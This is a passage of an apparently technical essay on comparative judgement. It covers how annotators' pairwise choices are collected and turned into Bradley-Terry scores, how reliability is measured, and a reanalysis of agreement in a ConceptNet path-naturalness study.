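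Participants rated naturalness first so that the other questions would not influence it. But this fully works only for the first image, because by the second they had already answered questions about blur and layout. They had also seen ten training examples for each dimension before starting. After several thousand images, "natural" may well have come to mean a mixture of the other factors, which would inflate the 0.97. A cleaner design would collect naturalness ratings from one group and factor ratings from another.

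### Who judges, and what they see

Jones and Alcock had three groups judge the same calculus answers: the students who had taken the test, experts (doctoral students and academics), and novices (nine social science students with no mathematics beyond the exams English pupils take at 16). Hamilton reports that the experts' scores correlated at 0.77 with the students' and at 0.64 with the novices'. Jones and Alcock had planned to base course marks on the students' judgements but used the experts' instead.

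A correlation of 0.64 is high for people who presumably could not follow the answers. Good answers may also tend to be longer or tidier, which people can see without understanding them. The novices scored 0.97 on a common index of internal consistency, against 0.93 and 0.89 for two halves of the expert group, although the novices may have made more judgements per answer. A researcher who had hired only novices would have found excellent consistency and no sign of a problem.

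Using novice annotators is less of a concern when they judge how natural everyday associations are, because ordinary speakers are arguably the experts on that. For preferences between products, the obvious annotators are the people who will use the products.

Annotators also need to be able to judge the whole item. Hamilton describes a study in which examiners compared 47-page exam scripts. They could not read everything, so some looked at algebra and geometry, some at the first few questions and some at the longer ones. The examiners thought this was unfair to candidates, and in effect they were using different criteria. Their ranking still correlated at 0.91 with one based on a mark scheme. Even a short item can be hard to judge as a whole. The calculus question asked about three topics, and some experts did not know how to compare a correct answer that skipped one topic with a complete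 answer with small errors.

### Ties and pairings

Zhou and colleagues made annotators pick a path even when neither seemed better. *MAUVE* (2021), which compares machine-written with human text, offered annotators five options: definitely A, slightly A, tie, slightly B and definitely B. It advised them to use ties sparingly. A tie option spares people an arbitrary choice, but it brings back the problem of personal thresholds, because annotators differ in how close two items must be before they call a tie. Forcing a choice does little harm if the software shuffles which item appears first, because toss-ups should then split about evenly over many judgements.

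"Definitely" is ambiguous too. Hamilton credits David Firth with observing that a judge can be very confident about a very small difference, for example when two pieces of work are identical except for one better-chosen adjective.

Next, the researcher has to decide which items to pair. Zhou and colleagues drew paths at random, so the two paths in a pair usually started and ended with different words. In one pair, all 16 annotators preferred a path from "school" to "country" over one from "point" to "woman". Someone looking for the best connection between "health" and "computer" instead needs to compare paths with the same two ends. Pairing only such paths would suit that use better, but annotators would then never compare a path about health with one about schools, so their choices alone could not put the two on a common scale.

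The researcher can also pair items of similar quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 match, so the even match gives nearly three times as much information. Software can pick close pairs as results come in, but this makes reliability harder to estimate, and Hamilton reports that No More Marking, the largest British platform, went back to random pairing.

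Jones and Davies note that more varied items give more reliable scores. A researcher could therefore raise reliability by adding some terrible items, without getting any better at ranking the good ones.

### Spending 10,000 judgements

Suppose a researcher can collect 10,000 judgements. Jones and Alcock told their students to expect each judgement to take three minutes, and at that rate the work would take 500 hours. The researcher could collect one judgement on each of 10,000 pairs, or several on each of fewer pairs. The table shows the case where, in every pair, 70% of all possible annotators would choose the same item.

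| Answers per pair | Number of pairs | Chance that the majority answer is the popular one | Approximate margin of error on the 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 70% | no estimate possible |
| 5 | 2,000 | 84% | ±40 points |
| 25 | 400 | 98% | ±18 points |

A researcher who wants scores doesn't need to know who won each pair, so this isn't a reason to collect more answers per pair. The model uses every answer, and chance errors on different pairs tend to cancel out. With 1,000 items, each item appears in 20 judgements on average under any of these plans. With one answer per pair, it is compared with 20 different items. With five, it is compared with only four, so an error in the score of any one of them matters more. By a rough calculation for random pairs that are all equally close, the typical error in the difference between two scores is about a fifth higher with five answers per pair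 than with one.

The number of items is a separate decision. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. At that rate, 10,000 judgements cover 2,000 items. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, found in 49 assessments that the number of comparisons affects reliability, but that reliability can level off, after which much more work brings little gain. These guidelines are for scoring the items themselves. A network like the one in the ConceptNet study needs far fewer comparisons per item.

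To measure disagreement as well, the researcher can follow the ConceptNet study and collect repeated answers on a separate sample of pairs. Collecting sixteen answers on each of 62 pairs uses 992 of the 10,000 judgements, which leaves 9,008 for pairs that get one answer each. Even if the repeated answers added nothing to the scores, the typical error would rise by only about 5%.

The number of annotators matters too. To collect 10,000 answers, researchers can ask ten people for 1,000 each or 200 people for 50 each. Ten people are easier to question afterwards, but the scores will then depend on what those ten take "natural" to mean.

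### How a definition comes back unannounced

A researcher who asks an open question can still impose a criterion through quality control. The screening pairs in the ConceptNet study did this to a small extent. Chen and colleagues placed ten "golden" images in each session and let participants continue only if their ratings were within one point of an expert's on more than 70% of those images. This is lenient on a five-point scale, but a participant with a different idea of naturalness could still fail.

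Training examples and earlier instructions can have the same effect. Six days before the calculus test, Jones and Alcock gave their students seven questions to think about, including whether the statements were correct and whether the layout helped the reader. They did not repeat the questions when the students judged, but the students had just written answers with them in mind, so "better conceptual understanding" was probably a less open question for them than its wording suggests.

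Bonuses for agreement are riskier. Hamilton suggests that part of a student's mark could depend on how well their judgements match the overall result. This would discourage carelessness and favours to friends, but it would also reward students for predicting the majority. A student who admires an unusual answer but expects classmates to prefer a neat one would then have a reason to vote for the neat one. The scores would become more consistent, but they would partly measure what students think other students value.

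Removing dissenters after the ratings are collected has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues dropped two participants whose ratings correlated only weakly with the average (0.19 and 0.28), and agreement on naturalness rose from 0.37 to 0.41. The two may have been careless or may have understood naturalness differently. The rise in agreement does not show which, because dropping the people who disagree most will almost always raise agreement.

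Jones and Alcock had a better reason to remove one of their expert judges, who had spent about ten seconds on each pair. Checking response times detects carelessness without favouring any view of what counts as understanding. Repeating a few pairs later in the session is another neutral check, although a careful annotator will sometimes change their answer on a close pair.

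## Turning choices into scores

A set of pairwise judgements lists the winner and loser of each comparison. To turn this list into scores, the researcher needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices and a way to find the scores that best fit the choices people made.

### From noisy impressions to probabilities

Suppose an annotator's impression of item 1 is its latent score m1 plus some random noise e1, and the impression of item 2 is m2 plus e2. The annotator picks the item that makes the better impression, so item 1 wins if

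e2 − e1 < m1 − m2.

How often this happens depends on the gap between the scores and the distribution of the noise. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such terms has a logistic distribution, so it falls below a gap d with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Setting d = m1 − m2 and multiplying top and bottom by exp(m1) gives exp(m1) / (exp(m1) + exp(m2)), which is the Bradley-Terry rule.

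Thurstone assumed that the noise was normal. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain when each assumption would make sense. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the noise is roughly normal. If it is the strongest of them, the noise usually follows the Gumbel curve. Nobody knows which describes a person judging a chain of words, but Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model usually give very similar scores. If both are scaled so that a gap of 0.85 means a 70% chance of winning, a 90% chance takes a gap of 2.20 under Bradley-Terry and 2.07 under Thurstone's model. They differ much only for very one-sided pairs, where a 99% chance takes gaps of 4.60 and 3.76 respectively.

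The source of the noise matters more than its shape. Thurstone started from a single observer whose impressions vary from one look to the next. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula from annotators whose judgements never change. Each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each item, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. A 70% probability could therefore mean that every annotator would choose item 1 70% of the time, or that 70% of annotators would always choose item 1 and the rest would always choose item 2. With one answer per pair, the data look the same in both cases. The second derivation also assumes that the biases are independent draws from one distribution, which is false if annotators fall into groups with different criteria.

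### Fitting the scores

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the whole set of choices. If the choices are independent once the scores are fixed, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise. For one pair the loss is

−log(p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of winner − score of loser))).

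p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The gradient, or slope, of this loss pushes the winner's score up by 1 − p and the loser's score down by the same amount. If the model gave an item a 95% chance of winning, the push is 0.05 when that item wins and 0.95 when it loses.

Surprising choices therefore move the scores most, which is sensible because a choice the model already rated as likely adds little information. But a mistaken click on an obvious pair also moves the scores more than a careful choice on a close one. The damage is limited because the push from one choice never exceeds 1.

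The pushes on an item add up to its actual number of wins minus the number expected under the model. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) uses this result as its starting point. The best scores are those that make the actual and expected numbers of wins equal for every item.

### Three items by hand

Suppose annotators compare each pair of A, B and C ten times. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C eight times. A then has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5.

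If all three scores start at zero, the model predicts ten wins for each item. A won five more than that and C five fewer, so A's score must rise and C's must fall. B's wins already match the prediction. The results are symmetrical around B, so we can leave B at 0 and give C the negative of A's score. We then only need to find A's score, which we can do by trying a few values.

| Score of A | Predicted chance of A over B | Predicted chance of A over C | Expected wins for A |
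|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 13.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 16.1 |
| 0.756 | 68% | 82% | 15.0 |

The fitted scores are about 0.756 for A, 0 for B and −0.756 for C. They don't reproduce the data exactly. The model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, compared with 70% in the data, and that A beats C 82% of the time, compared with 80%.

Odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A should beat C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. Annotators chose A over C slightly less often than that, so the fit spreads the mismatch across all three pairs. With ten comparisons per pair, a mismatch of two percentage points is much smaller than chance variation.

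The scores are also uncertain. By the usual approximation, the gap of 0.756 between A and B has a margin of error of about 1.1, so B could easily be as good as A. The ten direct comparisons of A and B alone would give a margin of about 1.4. The comparisons with C narrow it by adding indirect evidence about the gap.

### Why the scale has no zero

If we add 100 to all three scores, they become 100.756, 100 and 99.244. The gaps between them stay the same, so the predicted probabilities do too, and no further comparisons of these items could favour one set of scores over the other. Software therefore needs a convention to get a single answer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the two common ones, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to fix one chosen item's score at zero.

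A score therefore can't show that an item is "natural enough". A's 0.756 means that annotators tend to prefer A to B and C, but all three might be nonsense. If the scores must sum to zero, adding ten excellent items to the set will lower A's score even though A hasn't changed. A researcher can still keep the top 30% of items, since that needs only a ranking. To keep every item that makes sense, the researcher has to ask people to judge items one at a time, which brings back the personal thresholds that comparisons were meant to avoid.

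Scores from separate fits aren't comparable either. Suppose two schools each run their own assessment and set the average score to zero. An essay that scores 1 at the weaker school might lose to one that scores 0 at the stronger school. If both assessments include some of the same essays, a researcher can shift one set of scores until the scores of the shared essays match.

Two scales can differ in their unit as well as their zero. Bradley-Terry scores measure quality relative to the noise in the judgements, so careful annotators produce larger gaps between the same items than careless ones do. If the scales share at least two essays of different quality, the researcher can correct for the difference in unit too, but only roughly if they share just two.

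Reward models have the same limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons rather than an absolute measure. It recommends testing the reward model on new pairs, checking its effect on the model it is used to train, and checking its calibration, meaning whether items given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time.

### Scoring items nobody has compared

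So far each item has had its own score, which works when there are few items and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot ranking with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model. When researchers train a reward model, each answer, like each open-vocabulary path in the ConceptNet study, typically appears in only one comparison. The score then has to come from features that many items share.

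In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose a ConceptNet path's score is 3 times the average similarity of its linked words, minus 0.4 for every edge (both weights are invented). A path with similarity 0.5 and two edges scores 0.7, and one with similarity 0.3 and three edges scores −0.3. The gap is 1, so the model gives the first path a 73% chance of winning. Fitting the two weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the paths' features. Every comparison helps set the same two weights, and the fitted model can score any path with known features.

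Zhou and colleagues used an LSTM instead of the weighted sum, and developers of reward models use much larger networks, but the loss is the same. This approach assumes that the features contain what annotators respond to. Two paths with identical features must get identical scores, even if people strongly prefer one of them.

### Why one answer per pair can be enough

A single answer to a close question is nearly a coin toss, so it seems odd to train on thousands of them. It works because of the log loss. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose the first of two items. If the model predicts a probability p for that item, its average loss is

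−0.7 log(p) − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The average loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. It is lowest at exactly p = 0.7, so underconfident and overconfident predictions both increase it.

Zhou and colleagues make a slip in their proof here by maximising the expected likelihood without taking the logarithm. For this pair, the expected likelihood is highest at p = 1, so the model would learn to be certain of the more popular item. The network was actually trained on the log loss, and the conclusion is correct for that loss.

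When each pair gets only one answer, the average comes from similar pairs. If 70% of annotators would choose the first item in each of 1,000 different pairs with similar features, one answer per pair gives about 700 votes for the first items and 300 for the second. A function that must treat similar pairs alike will predict about 70% for the first item, with a margin of error of about three points. A function flexible enough to memorise each pair will instead predict nearly 100% for whichever item the annotator chose.

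Several assumptions hide in this argument:

- The answers are independent once the scores are fixed, and mistakes are random, not all in one direction.
- Some function that the network can learn comes close to the true scores, and training finds it.
- Similar features mean similar scores, and the training pairs cover the kinds of items that the researcher wants to score.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, the differences between a neural network's scores approach the true differences as the data grow. The guarantee is weak for items with many features. By their formula, with 300 features and a moderately smooth score, doubling the data reduces the main term in the error bound by only about 1%. Networks do much better in practice, presumably because the score depends mostly on a few combinations of features.

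*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no single score explains the choices, the fit still converges to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that annotators saw more often. Suppose annotators compare each pair ten times, and A always beats B, B always beats C, but A and C split five to five. The fitted gap between A and B is 0.756. If annotators instead compare A and C 100 times and again split evenly, the gap between A and B falls to about 0.10, although A still beats B every time. Two researchers could therefore hire the same annotators, ask the same question about the same items, and get different scores because they showed the pairs in different proportions.

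### Missing links and unbeaten items

Sometimes the comparisons can't determine the scores. If annotators compare essays only with essays and stories only with stories, adding a constant to every story's score doesn't change how well the scores fit the judgements. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of such data can rank an essay against a story. This is easy to miss, because software may still print a single list of scores. To check, the researcher can draw a line between each pair of items that annotators compared and see whether the lines connect the whole set.

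When only a few comparisons link two groups of items, they give only a rough estimate of the gap between the groups. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in the estimated gap between two items using effective resistance, a quantity from electrical circuits. If every comparison is a wire, two items with many short routes between them have low resistance, and their gap is easier to estimate. A second term in the bound depends on how well connected the whole network is. Suppose the only link between the essays and the stories is four comparisons of evenly matched items. The margin of error on the gap between the groups is then about 2 at best, however many essays annotators compare with other essays. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring item an 88% chance of winning, rather than 50%.

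The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons across the groups. Reward models face an extreme form of the problem because developers usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so only shared features connect the scores of answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers to different prompts, arguing that such answers tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. This may be too difficult when the criterion is undefined, since it's hard to say what "better" means between a recipe and a poem.

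Items that always win cause a different failure, because their expected wins can equal their actual wins only if the model gives them a 100% chance of winning, which requires an infinite score. In practice the score keeps growing for as long as the software runs. The same happens if a whole group of items never loses to the rest. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), scores are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. This condition often fails when there are few comparisons. An item with an 80% chance of winning each comparison will win ten out of ten about 11% of the time. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed judgements of 150 English essays with about 13 comparisons each, and eight of the essays had either won every comparison or lost every one.

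The standard remedy is regularisation, which pulls extreme scores back towards the middle. One method adds an imaginary item of average quality and gives every real item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against it. An item that won ten out of ten against average opponents then scores 3.7. With half a win and half a loss, it scores 3.0. The data show only that the item is very good, so its exact score depends on how strongly the researcher chooses to regularise.

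This choice has large effects when software pairs items of similar quality. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and its score then rises because it beat a strong essay. In the same reanalysis, Hamilton and Tawn found that the scores from one set of such judgements had a standard deviation of 4.60 without a penalty, 3.76 with the default penalty of a popular software package, and 1.91 with the penalty they favour. All the available data together suggested a true standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.5. Because reliability formulas compare the spread of scores with the error, an inflated spread makes an assessment look more reliable than it is. A stronger penalty corrected the spread for these judgements but shrank it too much for judgements of random pairs, so no setting suits every study.

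A Bayesian prior applies the same idea but gives each item a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. The researcher states in advance how widely scores are likely to vary. An unbeaten item then gets a high score with a wide range. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for student work and also estimates the uncertainty in each item's rank. But a prior can't replace missing comparisons between groups. If no essay is ever compared with a story, the model can give a definite estimate of the average gap between them only by assuming that the two groups are equally good.

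### Circular preferences

Bradley-Terry scores can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If people compare each pair ten times and each preference holds seven times, every item has ten wins and a score of zero, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either item winning in each pair. Three equally good items would get the same scores, even though people here have clear preferences.

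When nobody has defined the criterion, judgements can form circles, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces these circles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. An annotator might judge two chains by length when one is obviously longer, and by topic when the lengths are similar.

Researchers can detect a circle by comparing the fitted probabilities with the actual results on pairs that several people judged. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact test, which is that the log odds must sum to zero around every loop. In the worked example, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.31, well within chance for ten comparisons per pair, while in the circle it is 2.54. Researchers can't calculate these odds from one answer per pair, so they will miss circles unless they repeat some pairs.

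Fang and colleagues point out that 100 items form 4,950 pairs, each with its own probability, but the Bradley-Terry model has only 99 free numbers to describe them all. Richer models use more numbers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each item a list of numbers and combines two items' lists into a preference that reverses when the items swap places. For example, three items could sit evenly spaced around a circle, with each beating the next one clockwise.

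These models predict choices better when circles are common, but they don't produce the single score that the researcher wanted. The researcher could instead report each item's average win rate against all the others. This has a clear meaning even when preferences are circular, as long as every item faces similar opponents. If there are many strong circles, though, people probably have no single scale of "natural" for these items.

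### Careless annotators and contested items

The basic model treats every answer as equally reliable. Purely random carelessness tends to shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. If 30% of the answers are coin tosses, a 68% preference for A over B shrinks to 63%, and the gap between their scores falls from 0.76 to about 0.52. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking when the noise was otherwise moderate.

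A better model estimates a number β for how careful each annotator is, and multiplies the score gap by β before calculating the probability. For a gap of 1.5, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better item 95% of the time, one with β = 0.2 does so 57% of the time, and one with β = 0 guesses. Answers from people with a low β have less influence on the scores. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates annotator quality and item scores together, and *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does something similar for language models that act as graders.

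This needs a fair number of answers from each annotator, but not repeated answers to the same pair. It would therefore suit the dataset that *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, which has 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, each judged by one crowd worker. The dataset's creators couldn't report how well annotators agreed, and relied on hiring people whose approval rate on earlier tasks was at least 95%. That rate shows that previous employers accepted someone's work, which is weak evidence of careful judgement about arguments.

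Like dropping dissenters, using the model risks discounting a careful annotator with an unusual idea of naturalness along with the careless ones.

Some kinds of inattention can't be detected from how well the model fits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who partly fall back on a default, such as preferring familiar formats or short answers. If the default acts like a fixed bonus for each item, the Bradley-Terry model still fits perfectly, but the fitted scores include the bonus. Suppose A should score 0.5 higher than B, but B's familiar format adds 0.8 to its score. The fitted scores then put B ahead by 0.3.

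Sometimes the disagreement comes from the item. An unusual chain of associations might delight some people and baffle others, while a dull one gets the same lukewarm response from everyone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) returns to Thurstone's normal noise and gives each item its own spread as well as its own average. The probability that item 1 wins is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below

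(r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²),

where r1 and r2 are the averages and s1 and s2 are the spreads. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, item 1 wins about 84% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins only 64% of the time.

### Unfamiliar items

A scoring function gives a number to anything with the right features, including items unlike any in its training data. In the ConceptNet study, the network with two-number word embeddings transferred best, scoring 65.6% on science words and 65.5% on money words. The network with all 300 numbers scored higher on science words, at 67.7%, but fell to 62.1% on money words, so a researcher who tested only on science words would have picked it over the smaller one.

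The most direct check is to test the function on a deliberately different set of items, which shows how well it does on average but not which scores to distrust. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that ordinary reward models don't account for the uncertainty from limited training data, and describes models that give an upper and a lower bound with each score. One way to get such bounds is to train several networks and see how far their scores differ. Another is to treat some of a network's weights as uncertain, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does for the final layer.

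Wide bounds show where new judgements would help most. Narrow bounds do not guarantee that a score is right, because networks trained on the same judgements can all make the same mistake. If every natural path in the training data happened to be short, all the networks might agree on low scores for long paths that people would find natural.

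## Checking whether annotators share a criterion

When two annotators score an answer differently against a rubric, they can check its text. If the rubric gives a point for a worked example and the answer contains one, the annotator who withheld the point made a mistake. Annotators who disagree about which path is "more natural" have no definition to check, so agreement between people is most of the evidence that the word refers to one property. People can agree on the wrong property, so agreement doesn't establish validity, but a single "naturalness" score is hard to defend without agreement.

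Zhou and colleagues say their main contribution is showing that people's sense of naturalness is coherent enough to train a model on. Agreement between their annotators was quite low in their own data, though they describe it as high. The model still does well in the comparison.

### Why people disagree

Suppose 70% of answers favour path 1 and 30% favour path 2. The paths could be close in quality, many annotators could be guessing on an obvious pair, or people could have different criteria. Two randomly chosen people would agree 58% of the time in each case, but asking the same person again can distinguish the cases.

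| Cause of the 70–30 split | Chance that a person repeats their answer | What happens on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Close paths: everyone has a 70% chance of choosing path 1 | 58% | People agree when the gap is large |
| Carelessness: 40% of people answer carefully and 60% guess | 70% on average | The guessers also get obvious pairs wrong |
| Different criteria: 70% always choose path 1 and 30% always choose path 2 | 100% | The same people tend to side together |

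Real annotators will mix all three, and some will remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Still, if people agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they probably have different criteria.

Zhou and colleagues put each of 59 questions to 16 different people, so their sample measures how much people disagree but doesn't show why. The screening questions make heavy guessing unlikely. The remaining explanations are that the two paths are close in naturalness or that annotators use different criteria. Zhou and colleagues assume the first, writing that a question with no majority has two paths of about equal naturalness.

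One question split the annotators 8–8. Its first path went from "dream" through "state" and "city" to "population", and its second went from "desk" through "office" and "area" to "science". The two paths may be equally natural, or the annotators may have used different criteria. The second path starts with a very ordinary link and ends with a weak one, so people who judge a path by its start might consistently disagree with people who judge it by its worst step.

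### The 59 repeated questions

| Votes for the more popular path | Number of questions | Questions where the model chose that path | Model's average confidence in that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 7 | no majority | no majority |
| 9 | 11 | 5 | 52.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 60.1% |
| 11 | 8 | 7 | 64.4% |
| 12 | 11 | 7 | 56.6% |
| 13 | 5 | 4 | 70.0% |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 72.5% |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 89.8% |

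Annotators clearly agree more than they would by chance. If they had all chosen at random, a split of 14–2 or wider would occur about once in 240 questions, but it occurred in 11 of the 59. The model's choice matched the majority's in all 11. Its confidence also tends to rise with the size of the majority, so it has learned something about which pairs are close.

Zhou and colleagues used these votes to estimate the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on individual choices. A predictor that always picks the majority's path matches 662 of the 944 votes, or 70.1%. But each vote is compared with a majority it helped to form. If sixteen people voted by tossing coins, one path would usually win a majority by chance. The same method would then give a ceiling of 59.8%, although nobody can predict coin tosses with better than 50% accuracy.

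A recalculation from the published splits avoids this by predicting each of the 944 votes from the majority of the other 15 people's votes. When the split is 8–8, the prediction is always wrong, because leaving out one vote puts the other side ahead 8–7. These errors offset the predictions that are right by chance in splits such as 9–7, so annotators who tossed coins would score exactly 50% on average.

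| Prediction of one person's vote | Recalculated accuracy | Expected accuracy for coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 16 people | 70.1% (662 of 944) | 59.8% |
| Majority of the other 15 people | 64.2% (606 of 944) | 50% |
| The model | 63.3% (598 of 944) | 50% |
| One other person | 59.5% (4,216 of 7,080 pairs of votes) | 50% |

The model's figure includes the seven tied questions, where either choice matches half the votes.

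Two random annotators therefore agreed on only 59.5% of the questions. Kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used in the hate speech experiment, corrects such figures for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is about 0.19, about the same as for the annotators who gave their personal feelings about hateful posts. Those annotators agreed more often, but they gave most posts the same label, so their chance agreement was about 67%.

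"High agreement" is therefore too strong, but a kappa of 0.19 doesn't mean that people have different criteria, because kappa depends heavily on which pairs the researcher asks about. Two randomly drawn paths are often about equally good or bad. If Zhou and colleagues had asked only about pairs like those in the screening questions, kappa would have been close to 1 with the same annotators and the same understanding of "natural".

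The claim that the model performs close to the human limit is much better supported. The model predicted a person's vote better than a single other person did, and almost as well as 15 other people together. This is possible because it learned from thousands of answers, in which individual quirks partly cancel out.

The ceiling probably lies between 64.2% and 70.1%. The higher estimate is too high on average because it counts a person's own vote. The lower one is too low on average because it relies on 15 other people, who sometimes back the less popular path by chance. If the share of people who prefer each path follows a beta distribution across questions, with the spread implied by the 59.5%, the ceiling is about 68%. The model's best result on its main test was also about 68%. With only 59 questions, every figure here could be off by several points.

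### Measuring the reliability of the scores

Agreement on single pairs matters less to a researcher who only wants a score for each item. What matters then is whether the scores would come out the same with other annotators. Kinnear and colleagues identify two estimates of this in widespread use. One is the split-half correlation, which Bisson and colleagues used in the derivative study. The other is the scale separation reliability, or SSR, which needs only one fit:

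SSR = G² / (1 + G²),

where G is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by the typical error in the fitted scores. This is the same as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the fitted ones. Nobody knows the true scores, so software estimates their variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the fitted scores. If the fitted scores have a variance of 2.25 and the average squared error is 0.45, the true variance is about 1.80. The SSR is then 1.80 / 2.25, or 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between items.

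This formula comes from the analysis of ordinary tests, where people answer questions. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, checked whether it means the same thing for comparisons. For 27 sets of judgements, on things such as essays, CVs and mood boards, they split the annotators in half in every possible way, or in 1,000 ways when there were too many to try. They then compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves. The two should be about equal if the SSR works as intended.

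The SSR and the correlation between two halves of the annotators were about equal on average, but in a single study they could plausibly differ by as much as 0.3 in either direction. Verhavert and colleagues count this as small, which seems generous, since an SSR of 0.80 could then go with a correlation of 0.50 between two groups of annotators. The halves also weren't fully independent, because the software chose each annotator's pairs based partly on the pairs earlier annotators had been given. For a few assessments, Verhavert and colleagues could compare separate groups instead, and the results were similar.

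The same data suggest that reliability partly reflects how far annotators share a criterion. Seven recruitment consultants compared 42 CVs and reached an SSR of 0.88. Two groups of about 50 psychology students reached 0.62 and 0.66 on the same CVs. The consultants made more comparisons per CV, 22 against 15, but the formula suggests they would still have reached about 0.83 with 15. Perhaps recruiters learn a common idea of a good candidate. Seven people also bring fewer different ideas to the task than fifty, so replacing the consultants with another seven might change the scores more than replacing a group of students would.

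### Reliable scores from people who barely agree

In the ConceptNet sample, two people agreed only 59.5% of the time, but judgements like these can produce very reliable scores with enough comparisons. An item with a 60% chance of winning each comparison will win about six out of 10, give or take 1.5, and about 60 out of 100, give or take five. The random error shrinks relative to the number of comparisons, so a small but consistent preference becomes detectable.

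By a rough calculation, two people would agree on 59.5% of random pairs if Bradley-Terry scores had a standard deviation of 0.78. The reliability of the fitted scores would then depend on the number of comparisons as follows.

| Comparisons per item | Approximate reliability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

The agreement between two people is the same in every row, so we can infer very little from a reliability of 0.92 about whether any two annotators would make the same choice. The calculation also assumes that everyone shares one set of true scores and that their errors are independent.

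The reliability and validity of the scores depend heavily on the number of judgements, and less on the Bradley-Terry model than one might expect. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalyses published studies using raw scores instead of fitted ones. The raw scores were less reliable and less valid in only about a fifth of cases. This supports part of the conjecture that comparative judgement works mainly because it collects many opinions on each piece of work.

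Student work is usually easier to separate than random ConceptNet paths. In a meta-analysis of 49 assessments, Verhavert and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Reliability was more likely to level off when the judges were experts or fellow students than when they were novices.

In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma advise at least 41 comparisons per item, about four times the ten that Kinnear and colleagues consider generally sufficient. They simulated assessments in which they knew the true scores, so they could compare the SSR with the real reliability. Ten comparisons per item may well give good enough scores, but the SSR from so few can be misleading. The figure of 41 is also deliberately cautious, because it comes from the hardest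 case they considered, with only 20 items of fairly similar quality.

*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* also warns that the SSR can be too high when annotators have different "truths" in mind, meaning that an item has different true scores for different people. This is probably because the formula treats every answer as independent. If an annotator who cares only about neatness judges the same essay five times, the formula counts five separate pieces of evidence, although all five judgements reflect the same unusual opinion. The errors then cancel more slowly than the formula assumes. This is a serious limitation when the criterion is undefined, because the researcher needs to rule out different "truths".

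### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive software, which picks close pairs as results come in, can make the SSR misleadingly high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that an adaptive assessment can reach an SSR above 0.8 even when the judgements are random.

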